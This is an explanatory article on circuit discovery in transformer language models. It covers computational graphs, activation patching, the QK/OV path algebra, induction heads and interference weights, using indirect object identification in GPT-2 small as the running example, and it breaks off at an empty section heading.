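# Circuit discovery in transformer models and the limits of automated methods

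## What a circuit is and how the search for one proceeds

Circuit discovery is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs by examining its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the small part of the network, called a circuit, that produces it. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and a large share of it concerns GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

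### Inside a decoder transformer

The field's standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and researchers call the task of predicting it indirect object identification (IOI).

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and gets back a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. From then on, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and the layers only read from these vectors and add to them.

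GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward block. Each attention block has twelve heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position up to and including it. The more closely a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then sums the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. GPT-2 small is a decoder, which means that its heads can never draw on later tokens.

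An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. So heads are the only parts of the model that move information between tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put this point at the centre of their account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If the model is to answer "Mary", some head has to move information about Mary from the start of the sentence towards its end.

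After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations, including the normalisation steps omitted here.

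### The computational graph and the size of the search

The search for a circuit starts by representing the model as a computational graph. The nodes are usually the attention heads and MLP blocks, plus the input embedding and the output logits. An edge runs from one node to another if the second takes the first's output as input. Because every output stays in the residual stream as one term of a sum, a head in layer 9 reads the output of a head in layer 0 as directly as that of a head in layer 8. Each component therefore has an edge to every later one.

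GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so the nodes are few. The edges are not. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts them for the version of the graph in which a head's query, key and value inputs are separate. Number the layers *b* = 0 to 11. Before layer *b* there are 1 + 13*b* sources: the embedding, and thirteen components for each earlier layer. Each of the twelve heads reads all of these sources at three inputs. The MLP block reads the same sources plus the twelve heads of its own layer, and the final output reads all 157 sources in the model:

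$$\sum_{b=0}^{11}\big[\,36(1+13b) + (13+13b)\,\big] + 157 \;=\; 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 \;=\; 32{,}491$$

A circuit could in principle be any subset of these edges, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits, so testing them all is infeasible.

The figure of 32,491 depends on how the graph is drawn as well as on the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with only 2,041 edges, which is what the sum above gives if the twelve heads of a layer share a single input. Under the same scheme, Qwen3-4B, which has about thirty times as many parameters, has 43,993 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a finer graph, with a separate node for every component at each token position. This gives GPT-2 small about 590,000 edges on IOI prompts and Llama-3-8B about 25.7 million, though the total depends on prompt length.

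A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for a given behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made this definition testable in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They knock out every node outside the circuit, run what remains, and treat the resulting logits as the circuit's output. The result depends on the choices made in setting up the test. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial part of the model's performance, given a particular graph, edge-selection method and measure of success. This is also the safer way to read any paper that claims to have found "the" circuit for a task.

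### Where the method came from

The idea of a circuit came from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and described circuits as features joined by weights, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to something recognisable. One circuit detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. The paper also speculated, with only anecdotal support, that similar circuits form in different models. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic extended this work to transformers, though only to models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Both groups worked out algorithms largely from the weights. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI) in a real language model.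 They did this by hand, mainly by intervening on activations while the model processed chosen prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, and faster methods based on gradients followed. More recently, *MechRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to prune edges. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent finds circuits for new ones without a fresh search.

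The change in 2022 matters more than the change in 2023 because a claim about activations on chosen prompts applies, at first, only to those prompts, whereas a claim about weights applies to the network itself.

### The steps of a search, and what each one fixes

Conmy and colleagues drew a common workflow from several earlier papers. Divided slightly more finely than in their version, it has seven steps: a researcher chooses a behaviour, builds clean and corrupted prompts, chooses a metric, chooses the unit of analysis, intervenes, selects a subgraph and tests it. Each step fixes a choice that later steps cannot change.

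The behaviour has to be narrow, and the model has to be good at it, since there is no point in looking for the mechanism of something the model does not reliably do. GPT-2 small meets this requirement on IOI, where it ranked the indirect object above the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Researchers therefore develop methods on well-defined behaviours with one right answer, and success there is weak evidence that the methods work on vaguer behaviours, such as flattery or hedging.

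The next step is to write prompts in matched pairs. Each pair has a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is similar but changes the information the behaviour depends on. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted version uses a starting year ending in 01, so the year no longer rules out particular endings. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but leaves no right answer.

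The search can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how much turns on this by listing several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. Applied to the Mary and John sentence, their list looks like this:

| Corrupted names (clean: Mary and John … John) | What differs from the clean prompt | What the comparison traces |
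|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | The names, but not the structure | Where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is repeated | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name is repeated | Whether the model registers a repetition at all |
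| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names, and no repetition | All the relevant components |

Two researchers who both say they study IOI but pick different rows are running different experiments. Good pairs also take a lot of work to make. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who present *CircuitKIT*, a software library for this kind of analysis, call making pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

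The prompts also define the task, since the search algorithm never receives the phrase "indirect object identification". Conmy and colleagues formally define a task as a set of prompts on which the model's predictions show a pattern, together with a set of prompts where the pattern is absent. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) likewise argues that a task is a human concept without a formal specification, and that a dataset stands in for it. In the original IOI study, the dataset was built from fifteen templates, fixed sentence patterns into which the researchers inserted random names, places and objects, each a single token long. A circuit found with that dataset is evidence about how GPT-2 small handles those fifteen patterns. It may well hold for English sentences with indirect objects in general, but showing that would take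 further evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results give no information about behaviour outside the prompt distribution that produced them.

The metric turns the behaviour into a number. For IOI, it is usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". The average in GPT-2 small is 3.56, and on a single prompt that difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the mean probability of the right name is only 49%, and much of the rest goes to continuations other than the two names. The logit difference measures how the model chooses between the names but does not measure how it comes to expect a name at all. A different metric, such as one that compares the full probability distributions before and after an intervention, can bring in components that the logit difference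 misses.

A researcher can choose whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or learned features as the nodes of the graph, with or without a separate node for each token position. The resulting circuit cannot show anything smaller than the chosen nodes or any component left out of the graph. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks in any of their main experiments, so their circuit contains only heads, even though removing every MLP block after the first leaves the model unable to do the task.

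Then the intervening begins. In activation patching, one runs the model on both prompts, stores the internal values, and runs it again with a single value swapped in from the other run. If the metric moves, that component matters for the difference between the prompts. Ablation has a cruder aim, which is to remove a component's contribution altogether, and this requires a decision about what to put in its place:

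- Zero is the obvious candidate, but an arbitrary one. Later components may depend on the usual average output of the one that has gone, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- An average over many prompts erases what varies among them and keeps what they share, so the choice of those prompts matters again. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would preserve the fact that a name occurs twice, which is just what the model needs. Hence the three unrelated names.
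- A value from one other prompt has the advantage that the model really does produce it. Conmy and colleagues prefer this option, because zeros and averages can push the model into states that no actual text would cause.

Most automated methods select the subgraph by ranking edges. They score each edge on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces enough of the full model's behaviour, commonly 80%. Rai and colleagues point out that averaging builds in the assumption that the model processes every prompt in the dataset in the same way. If the model used one mechanism for half of the prompts and another for the rest, the procedure would still return one circuit, and no step would reveal that there were two mechanisms.

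The last step is to test the circuit. The standard test measures faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The test prompts are usually new sentences from the same templates, so they guard against little besides results that depend on the particular names in the prompts.

Manual work also includes explaining what each part does. A human analyst alternates between locating components and interpreting them, and uses each to correct the other. Automated pipelines, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them, start with the full graph, compute scores, use them to select a subgraph, and measure its faithfulness. The output is a list of edges, and someone still has to work out which algorithm they implement. Researchers also repeat the whole sequence with a slightly different dataset or unit until the explanation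 satisfies them. The process has no fixed stopping point, and stopping when the circuit looks sensible biases the results toward sensible-looking circuits.

A subgraph found on one set of prompts does not necessarily show how the model works. Rai and colleagues warn that a single faithful circuit can contain several mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that different circuits are not necessarily different mechanisms. In their experiments on a copying task, repeated searches returned visibly different subgraphs that performed the same function. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the edge list or the faithfulness score alone, so they have to test each circuit on prompts other than the ones that produced it.

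## Writing a transformer as a sum of paths

A circuit read directly from a model's weights would not depend on the choice of prompts. Elhage and colleagues worked out how much this approach can explain in transformers that have attention heads but no MLP blocks. It explains most of a one-layer model, but a two-layer model already takes some further investigation. In a model like GPT-2, the approach covers only part of the computation. The algebra is still useful for these larger models because it defines precisely what it means for one head to read another's output.

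### The residual stream as a sum

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, $x_i^{0}$ for the embedding it starts from, and $c(x)_i$ for what component $c$ adds. After the last layer,

$$x_i^{\text{final}} \;=\; x_i^{0} + \sum_{c} c(x)_i .$$

A component can remove earlier content only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. If we ignore normalisation for now, the logits are a sum of the same terms, each multiplied by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, because $W_U$ is linear. Each component therefore makes a direct contribution to the score of "Mary" in the Mary and John sentence, and we can calculate each contribution separately.

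If one component writes to the stream through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads through $W_{\text{in}}$, the later component receives $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ times whatever the earlier one computed. This product is called a virtual weight. Virtual weights are worth interpreting, rather than the stream's individual coordinates, because those coordinates are arbitrary. If we rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before.

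Code and textbooks usually describe an attention block in a way that hides this structure. They stack the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into a block for each head gives

$$\big[\,W_O^{1}\; W_O^{2}\; \cdots\,\big]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} \;=\; \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h},$$

which is the same calculation written as separate heads that each add their own vector to the stream. No head depends on another head in its own layer. This is why a researcher may treat a single head as a node of the computational graph.

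### What one head computes

Let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values, $W_O$ its output matrix, and $A_{ij}$ the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head then adds the following to the stream at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_j\big).$$

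Real models also divide the score by a constant, which changes nothing here. The four matrices appear only in two pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$ determines which positions the head attends to, and Elhage and colleagues call it the QK circuit. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head moves from those positions, and they call it the OV circuit. Confusingly, "circuit" here means a matrix inside one head rather than a subgraph that has to be found.

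Queries and keys mean little on their own, because one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and undo the change in $W_K$ without changing any attention score. The QK and OV circuits are separate, so a head can select a position because of one property and copy a different property from it.

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists 768 dimensions for the stream in GPT-2 small and 64 for the queries, keys and values of each head. $W_{OV}$ is therefore a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but it is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix, so 98,304 numbers determine it and its rank is at most 64. This means the head reads from at most 64 of the 768 directions in the stream and writes to at most 64. Two heads can share the stream without affecting each other if the later one reads from directions the earlier one does not write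 to. If the directions overlap, the heads may be working together, and a researcher can measure the overlap from the weights.

### One layer, expanded into tokens

Let $t_i$ be the vector that has a 1 in the place of the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $W_E t_i$ is that token's embedding. In a model with a single attention layer, each head reads embeddings and nothing else. Substituting the embeddings into the head formula and multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives

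$$\text{logits}_i \;=\; W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues write the same thing more compactly as $\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_UW^h_{OV}W_E$. The factor to the left of each $\otimes$ mixes positions, and the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position. Every term is a path from input tokens to output scores.

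The term $W_U W_E$ is the direct path, along which the embedding reaches the output without passing through any head. It moves no information between positions, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The term for a head contains $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the effect that attending to one token has on the logit of another. A similar table, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention score between any two tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, about twenty times the number of parameters in GPT-2 small. But each table is a product of matrices with a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so its entries are far from independent, and one can work with it without storing it in full. For example, splitting the product at the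 bottleneck and multiplying the two halves in the opposite order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues.

The LessWrong tutorial *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* plots these tables for small models. It trains models with one layer and one head to output the largest number in a list of two to six integers between 0 and 63. In the OV table, every number raises its own score most, so the head copies whatever it attends to. The QK table looked like noise until the tutorial added the vectors that encode position, which revealed a clean pattern of larger numbers getting higher attention scores. The model therefore attends to the largest number and copies it, and the plots show this for every pair of numbers without running the model on any of them.

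Position vectors complicate GPT-2 in the same way, because GPT-2 adds them to the residual stream. If $e$ is a token's embedding and $p$ its position vector, then an attention score in the first layer, before normalisation, expands into four parts:

$$(e_i+p_i)^{\top}W_{QK}(e_j+p_j) = e_i^{\top}W_{QK}e_j + e_i^{\top}W_{QK}p_j + p_i^{\top}W_{QK}e_j + p_i^{\top}W_{QK}p_j .$$

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses a decomposition of this kind, with terms for tokens, positions and mixtures of the two, to study how GPT-2's first layer starts to join word fragments into meaningful units. It explains several important aspects of this process from the weights alone, whereas earlier work relied on chosen inputs and interventions. The analysis covers only the first layer.

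### Skip-trigrams and their errors

In the one-layer model, the two tables of a head combine into patterns of three tokens. The current token B attends to an earlier token A, and this changes the score of a possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram and write it as "A … B C", where any amount of text can separate A from B. They describe a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of bigrams, which come from the direct path, and skip-trigrams, which come from the heads.

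Most of the skip-trigrams they found do some form of copying. For example, if "Ralph" with a space before it appeared earlier, and the current token is the fragment "R" without a space, some heads raise the score of "alph". They counted copying heads using the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises the score of that same combination, and the sum of all the eigenvalues equals the sum of each token's effect on its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens when the head attends to them, so the measure is not proof of copying, but inspecting the tables by hand supported the same conclusion.

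The factored form also forces a head to make mistakes. For example, if a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its QK table must give "keep" a high attention score from both "in" and "at", and its OV table must raise "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". Because the OV table doesn't depend on the current token, the head also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". For a three-token pattern, the head can only multiply a function of (source, current) by a function of (source, next), so no choice of weights lets it treat the four combinations separately. Other heads or the direct path may offset the error. Elhage and colleagues found such bugs often. Reading the weights explains these bugs, which would look baffling from the model's behavior alone.

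The ensemble description is too strong if it means that each table entry can be understood alone. Attention weights at a position sum to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the rest. Suppose two earlier tokens, "a" or "A" followed by "b" or "B", determine the next one: "+" if their cases agree and "−" if they differ. Either token alone leaves the answers equally likely, so no sum of skip-trigram scores can solve the task, but two heads can. One head attends almost entirely to "A" whenever it is present and writes nothing for it. When "A" is absent, the head attends to the second token instead and writes "+" for "b" or "−" for "B". A mirror-image head handles the cases that start with "A". The entry linking "b" to "+" is therefore correct only in contexts without an "A", and finding this out requires checking the attention scores of every token that might compete with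 "b". Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that the softmax depends on all the source tokens, but they say little about it.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query. In its account, no algorithmic mystery remains, but the tables hold far more than a person can keep in mind. The claim that no algorithmic mystery remains seems slightly too strong, because tokens compete for attention.

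### Two layers and composition

With a second attention layer, heads can read what other heads wrote. Let $g$ stand for a head in the first layer and $h$ for one in the second. Each layer contributes a factor of "identity plus heads", and multiplying out gives

$$\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E \;+\; \sum_{g}A^{g}\otimes W_UW^{g}_{OV}W_E \;+\; \sum_{h}A^{h}\otimes W_UW^{h}_{OV}W_E \;+\; \sum_{h,\,g}(A^{h}A^{g})\otimes W_UW^{h}_{OV}W^{g}_{OV}W_E .$$

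Two layers with twelve heads each give 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths. The general count is $(H+1)^L$ for $L$ layers of $H$ heads, because a path passes through at most one head in each layer. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory of how such circuits form on the same set of products. For the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, the formula gives about 23 trillion paths through the heads alone, too many to inspect one at a time.

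The sum above covers only what the heads move. The second layer's attention patterns also depend on the first layer, since its queries and keys now come from a stream that contains the first layer's output. A head in a later layer can use an earlier head's output in three places:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's queries. The relevant product is $(W^{h}_{QK})^{\top}W^{g}_{OV}$.
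- In K-composition, it changes the keys, through $W^{h}_{QK}W^{g}_{OV}$.
- In V-composition, it changes the values, through $W^{h}_{OV}W^{g}_{OV}$.

V-composition gives the 144 terms at the end of the expansion. In each term, one head moves information and a later head moves it again, so the pair acts like one extra head with attention pattern $A^hA^g$ and OV circuit $W^{h}_{OV}W^{g}_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition are more complex. They make attention at one position depend on what an earlier head brought there from another position, and this gives two-layer models most of their extra power.

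To see which heads compose, one can divide the size of the relevant matrix product by the sizes of its two factors, then subtract the value expected from random matrices of the same shape. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, this measure seemed to show only K-composition, between a single first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. They later found a bug in the library that calculated the sizes. The corrected diagram still shows the main K-composition link but also more composition overall. For example, two of the second-layer heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

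### An induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads in that connection are induction heads. Given a text of the form "A B … A", they raise the score of "B". A one-layer model cannot do this in general, because each of its keys depends only on the token at that position and the position itself, so the key for "B" contains no information about the token before it. Two heads can do it together, as the example "A B C A" shows.

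The first-layer head is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before. At the position of "B", it copies the identity of "A" into the residual stream. The stream there then holds both the token "B" and the fact that "A" came before it, in directions that later heads can read separately.

The induction head then works at the final "A". Its query encodes the current token, "A". Its keys read the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so each key encodes the preceding token instead of the token at its own position:

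| Position | Token | What the previous-token head copied there | Match with the query "A" | What the induction head would copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | the start marker | no | A |
| 2 | B | A | yes | B |
| 3 | C | B | no | C |
| 4 | A | C | no | A |

The match makes the head attend to position 2. The OV circuit now reads the token at that position, not the one before it, and raises the score of "B". When there is no earlier occurrence to match, the head attends to the start marker and contributes almost nothing.

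In the algebra, the match is a K-composition term. If the previous-token head attends fully from $j$ to $j-1$, the term adds the following to the attention score between the current position $i$ and a candidate $j$:

$$t_i^{\top}\,\big(W_E^{\top}\,W^{h}_{QK}\,W^{g}_{OV}\,W_E\big)\,t_{j-1} .$$

The algorithm works only if the table in brackets has large entries where a token is matched with itself and the induction head's OV table copies. Elhage and colleagues checked both conditions with the eigenvalue measure, and all the induction heads were at the extreme where both tables have mostly positive eigenvalues. They had picked these heads partly for their strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee the result, because a strong connection could have had mixed or negative eigenvalues.

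Their more convincing test used sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Such text looks nothing like the training data, and knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help to predict it. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The explanation drawn from the weights thus correctly predicted behaviour on a completely different kind of input, which is about as much as one could ask of it.

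The example also shows how attention patterns alone can mislead. Anyone who looked only at the induction head's pattern would see it attend to "B" and miss the head that made this possible. A gradient-based method can also assign little importance to the earlier "A", even though the match depends on it, because when a head attends to one position with near certainty, a small change in the key barely changes the softmax output.

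A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. In a model that stores positions in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, an early head can find the previous "A" and copy its position, and a later head can use that position in its query to attend one place further on. Musat and colleagues trained small attention-only transformers in which several induction circuits were possible. The random starting weights determined which circuit formed, and sharp boundaries separated the regions of starting weights that led to each one. Two models can therefore continue repeated text equally well and have different connections between their heads.

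### How much the longer paths matter

In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues wanted to ignore virtual attention heads because V-composition looked weak, but the 144 weak terms might still have a meaningful combined effect. They could not ablate these heads directly, because a virtual head exists only in the expanded equation and has no activation of its own to delete. Instead, they ran the model several times to measure the combined effect.

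The first run records every attention pattern, and all later runs force the heads to use those patterns. In the second run, the researchers save each head's output but add zeros to the stream in its place, so the loss reflects the direct path alone. In the third run, they add the outputs they saved in the second. Those outputs came from a stream containing only embeddings, so the loss now reflects paths through at most one head. Each further run allows paths through one more head, and the drop in loss from one run to the next measures what the longer paths contribute.

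Paths through two heads had a small marginal effect. The direct path and single heads accounted for most of the effect, and among the single heads, those in the second layer mattered most. This isn't evidence against the importance of Q- and K-composition, because the forced attention patterns already include their effect. The second-layer heads matter so much largely because K-composition determines where they attend.

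Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads might matter much more in larger models, because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the depth and a pair can perform functions that would waste a whole head. They noticed that heads often attend one token back but not two, possibly because two previous-token heads in a row already cover that case. Whether virtual heads matter more in larger models is still an open question. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of attention layers into learned subcomponents, some of which spread across several heads, but acknowledges that it does not study how these combine across layers to form something like virtual heads.

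### What the algebra leaves out

MLP blocks are the largest omission from the attention-only algebra. They hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and many of the attention heads interact with them, so the algebra can explain less than a third of a model. One cannot multiply matrices through a neuron's nonlinear function, but one can analyze the paths on either side of it. In a one-layer model with an MLP block, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{OV}W_E$ shows how each attended token affects each neuron's input, and $W_UW_{\text{out}}$ shows how each neuron affects the logits. The LessWrong tutorial applied this to a small model trained to add two numbers. The neurons' inputs rose and fell periodically as the number increased, which suggested an algorithm built from sines and cosines. Further analysis confirmed that such an algorithm explains most, but not quite all,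 of the model's performance.

Layer normalisation is a milder problem. GPT-2 applies it whenever a block reads from the stream, and Nanda divides it into four steps: subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, multiply by learned scales and add a learned offset. Only the division is nonlinear, and one can fold the other steps into neighbouring matrices. The division multiplies the whole vector at a position by a single number, so it leaves the paths intact and rescales all those that pass through the same point by the same factor. But that number depends on everything in the stream at that position and differs between layers, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of two paths that go through different layers.

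The expansion treats each attention pattern $A^h$ as given, but the softmax calculates it from the input. One way around this is to imagine running the model twice, first to record the patterns and then with those patterns frozen. On the second run, an attention-only model without normalisation is exactly linear in its input tokens, and each path has a definite contribution. However, that contribution is specific to one prompt. Changing "John" to "Alice" may change the patterns themselves, and the frozen sum doesn't include that effect. Measuring it requires an intervention such as activation patching.

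### Interference weights

Even in a model without these problems, a large entry in one of the tables may do nothing useful. A small model has to fit thousands of token embeddings into a few hundred dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to each other. When training strengthens a useful connection between two tokens, it also creates accidental connections between other tokens whose embeddings point in similar directions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these accidental connections in artificial networks, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for them in a transformer trained on real text.

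Their model, trained at Anthropic, has one layer with four heads and an MLP block, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalisation and biases so that each path is a fixed product of matrices. They also replaced the MLP block with 4,096 learned features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, plus an error term for what the features miss. Writing out every connection among tokens, positions, features and logits turned the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They define an interference weight as a virtual weight that is either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

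In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct-path weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, though a researcher reading the table would have every reason to think it meant something.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when one removes the weight, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. Effectiveness ignores whether a change is good or bad and estimates how much the weight alters the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that goes directly to the logit of token $j$, it is

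$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,s^{2}\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\big],$$

where $s$ is how active the source is, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. The formula explains how a large weight can be inert. If other paths make "utions" wildly improbable whenever "IN" is the current token, then $p_j$ is close to zero and the size of $w$ hardly matters. The effectiveness of that weight is about a thousand times lower than that of the strongest weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "E" in second place, among other upper-case continuations that make sense.

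Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Raw weights are informative for some features but misleading for others. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as expected. Another feature, which activates on line breaks in computer code, depends mainly on negative weights from whitespace tokens and on input from attention when the context contains code. Its largest positive weights make it look dependent on position in the text, but position has little net effect because its direct effect and its effect through attention almost cancel. The weight from the line-break token itself is one of many weakly positive weights, so it is easy to miss.

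Effectiveness is a much better guide than size, though an imperfect one. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and within each type of connection the best affected the loss at least ten times as much as any harmful one. The less effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones. The model's loss is about 3.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

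Removing interference does not leave the hoped-for sparse set of connections that a person could read as a circuit, at least in these units. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and tens of percent were still helpful after allowing for statistical uncertainty. That leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model. By a looser standard, about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but even 2% of 331 million weights is more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from describing the model by single tokens and these particular features, and that no better scoring rule would fix it.

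The model is tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections, but it could not have removed the bottleneck that produces them. A poor choice of features cannot explain the connection from "IN" to "utions", because both are plain tokens. The result seems solid enough to show that a large weight in a language model is not, by itself, evidence of a mechanism. One also has to know from the data how often the weight's source is active and whether its target is ever plausible when that source is active.

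Using data makes the analysis depend on a chosen set of texts again. Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over the training text, so a weight that is inert there might well affect the output on an unusual prompt where the competing paths contribute little. Discarding such weights does little harm when explaining ordinary behaviour, but for rare or adversarial inputs it would remove some of the connections most likely to matter.

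## Testing one component by patching its activation

A model's weights show which connections could matter, but a researcher has to intervene while the model runs to find out which ones matter on a given sentence. Activation patching is one way to intervene, and it works on MLP blocks as well as attention heads. The effect it measures includes any change in the attention patterns, so it covers much of what the algebra of paths leaves out.

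### Three runs of the model

In the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define, the method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by its stored clean value. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.

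Take the Mary and John sentence as the clean prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "John". Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and that patching in one head's clean output raises it from −3 to −1.5. The usual score divides that rise by the whole gap between the two prompts:

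$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} \;=\; \frac{-1.5-(-3)}{3-(-3)} \;=\; 0.25$$

This head restores a quarter of the difference. Repeating the third run for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads shows how much of the difference each one restores. These scores need not add up to 1, because components interact. A head that pushes the model away from the right answer gets a negative score.

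### Noising and denoising

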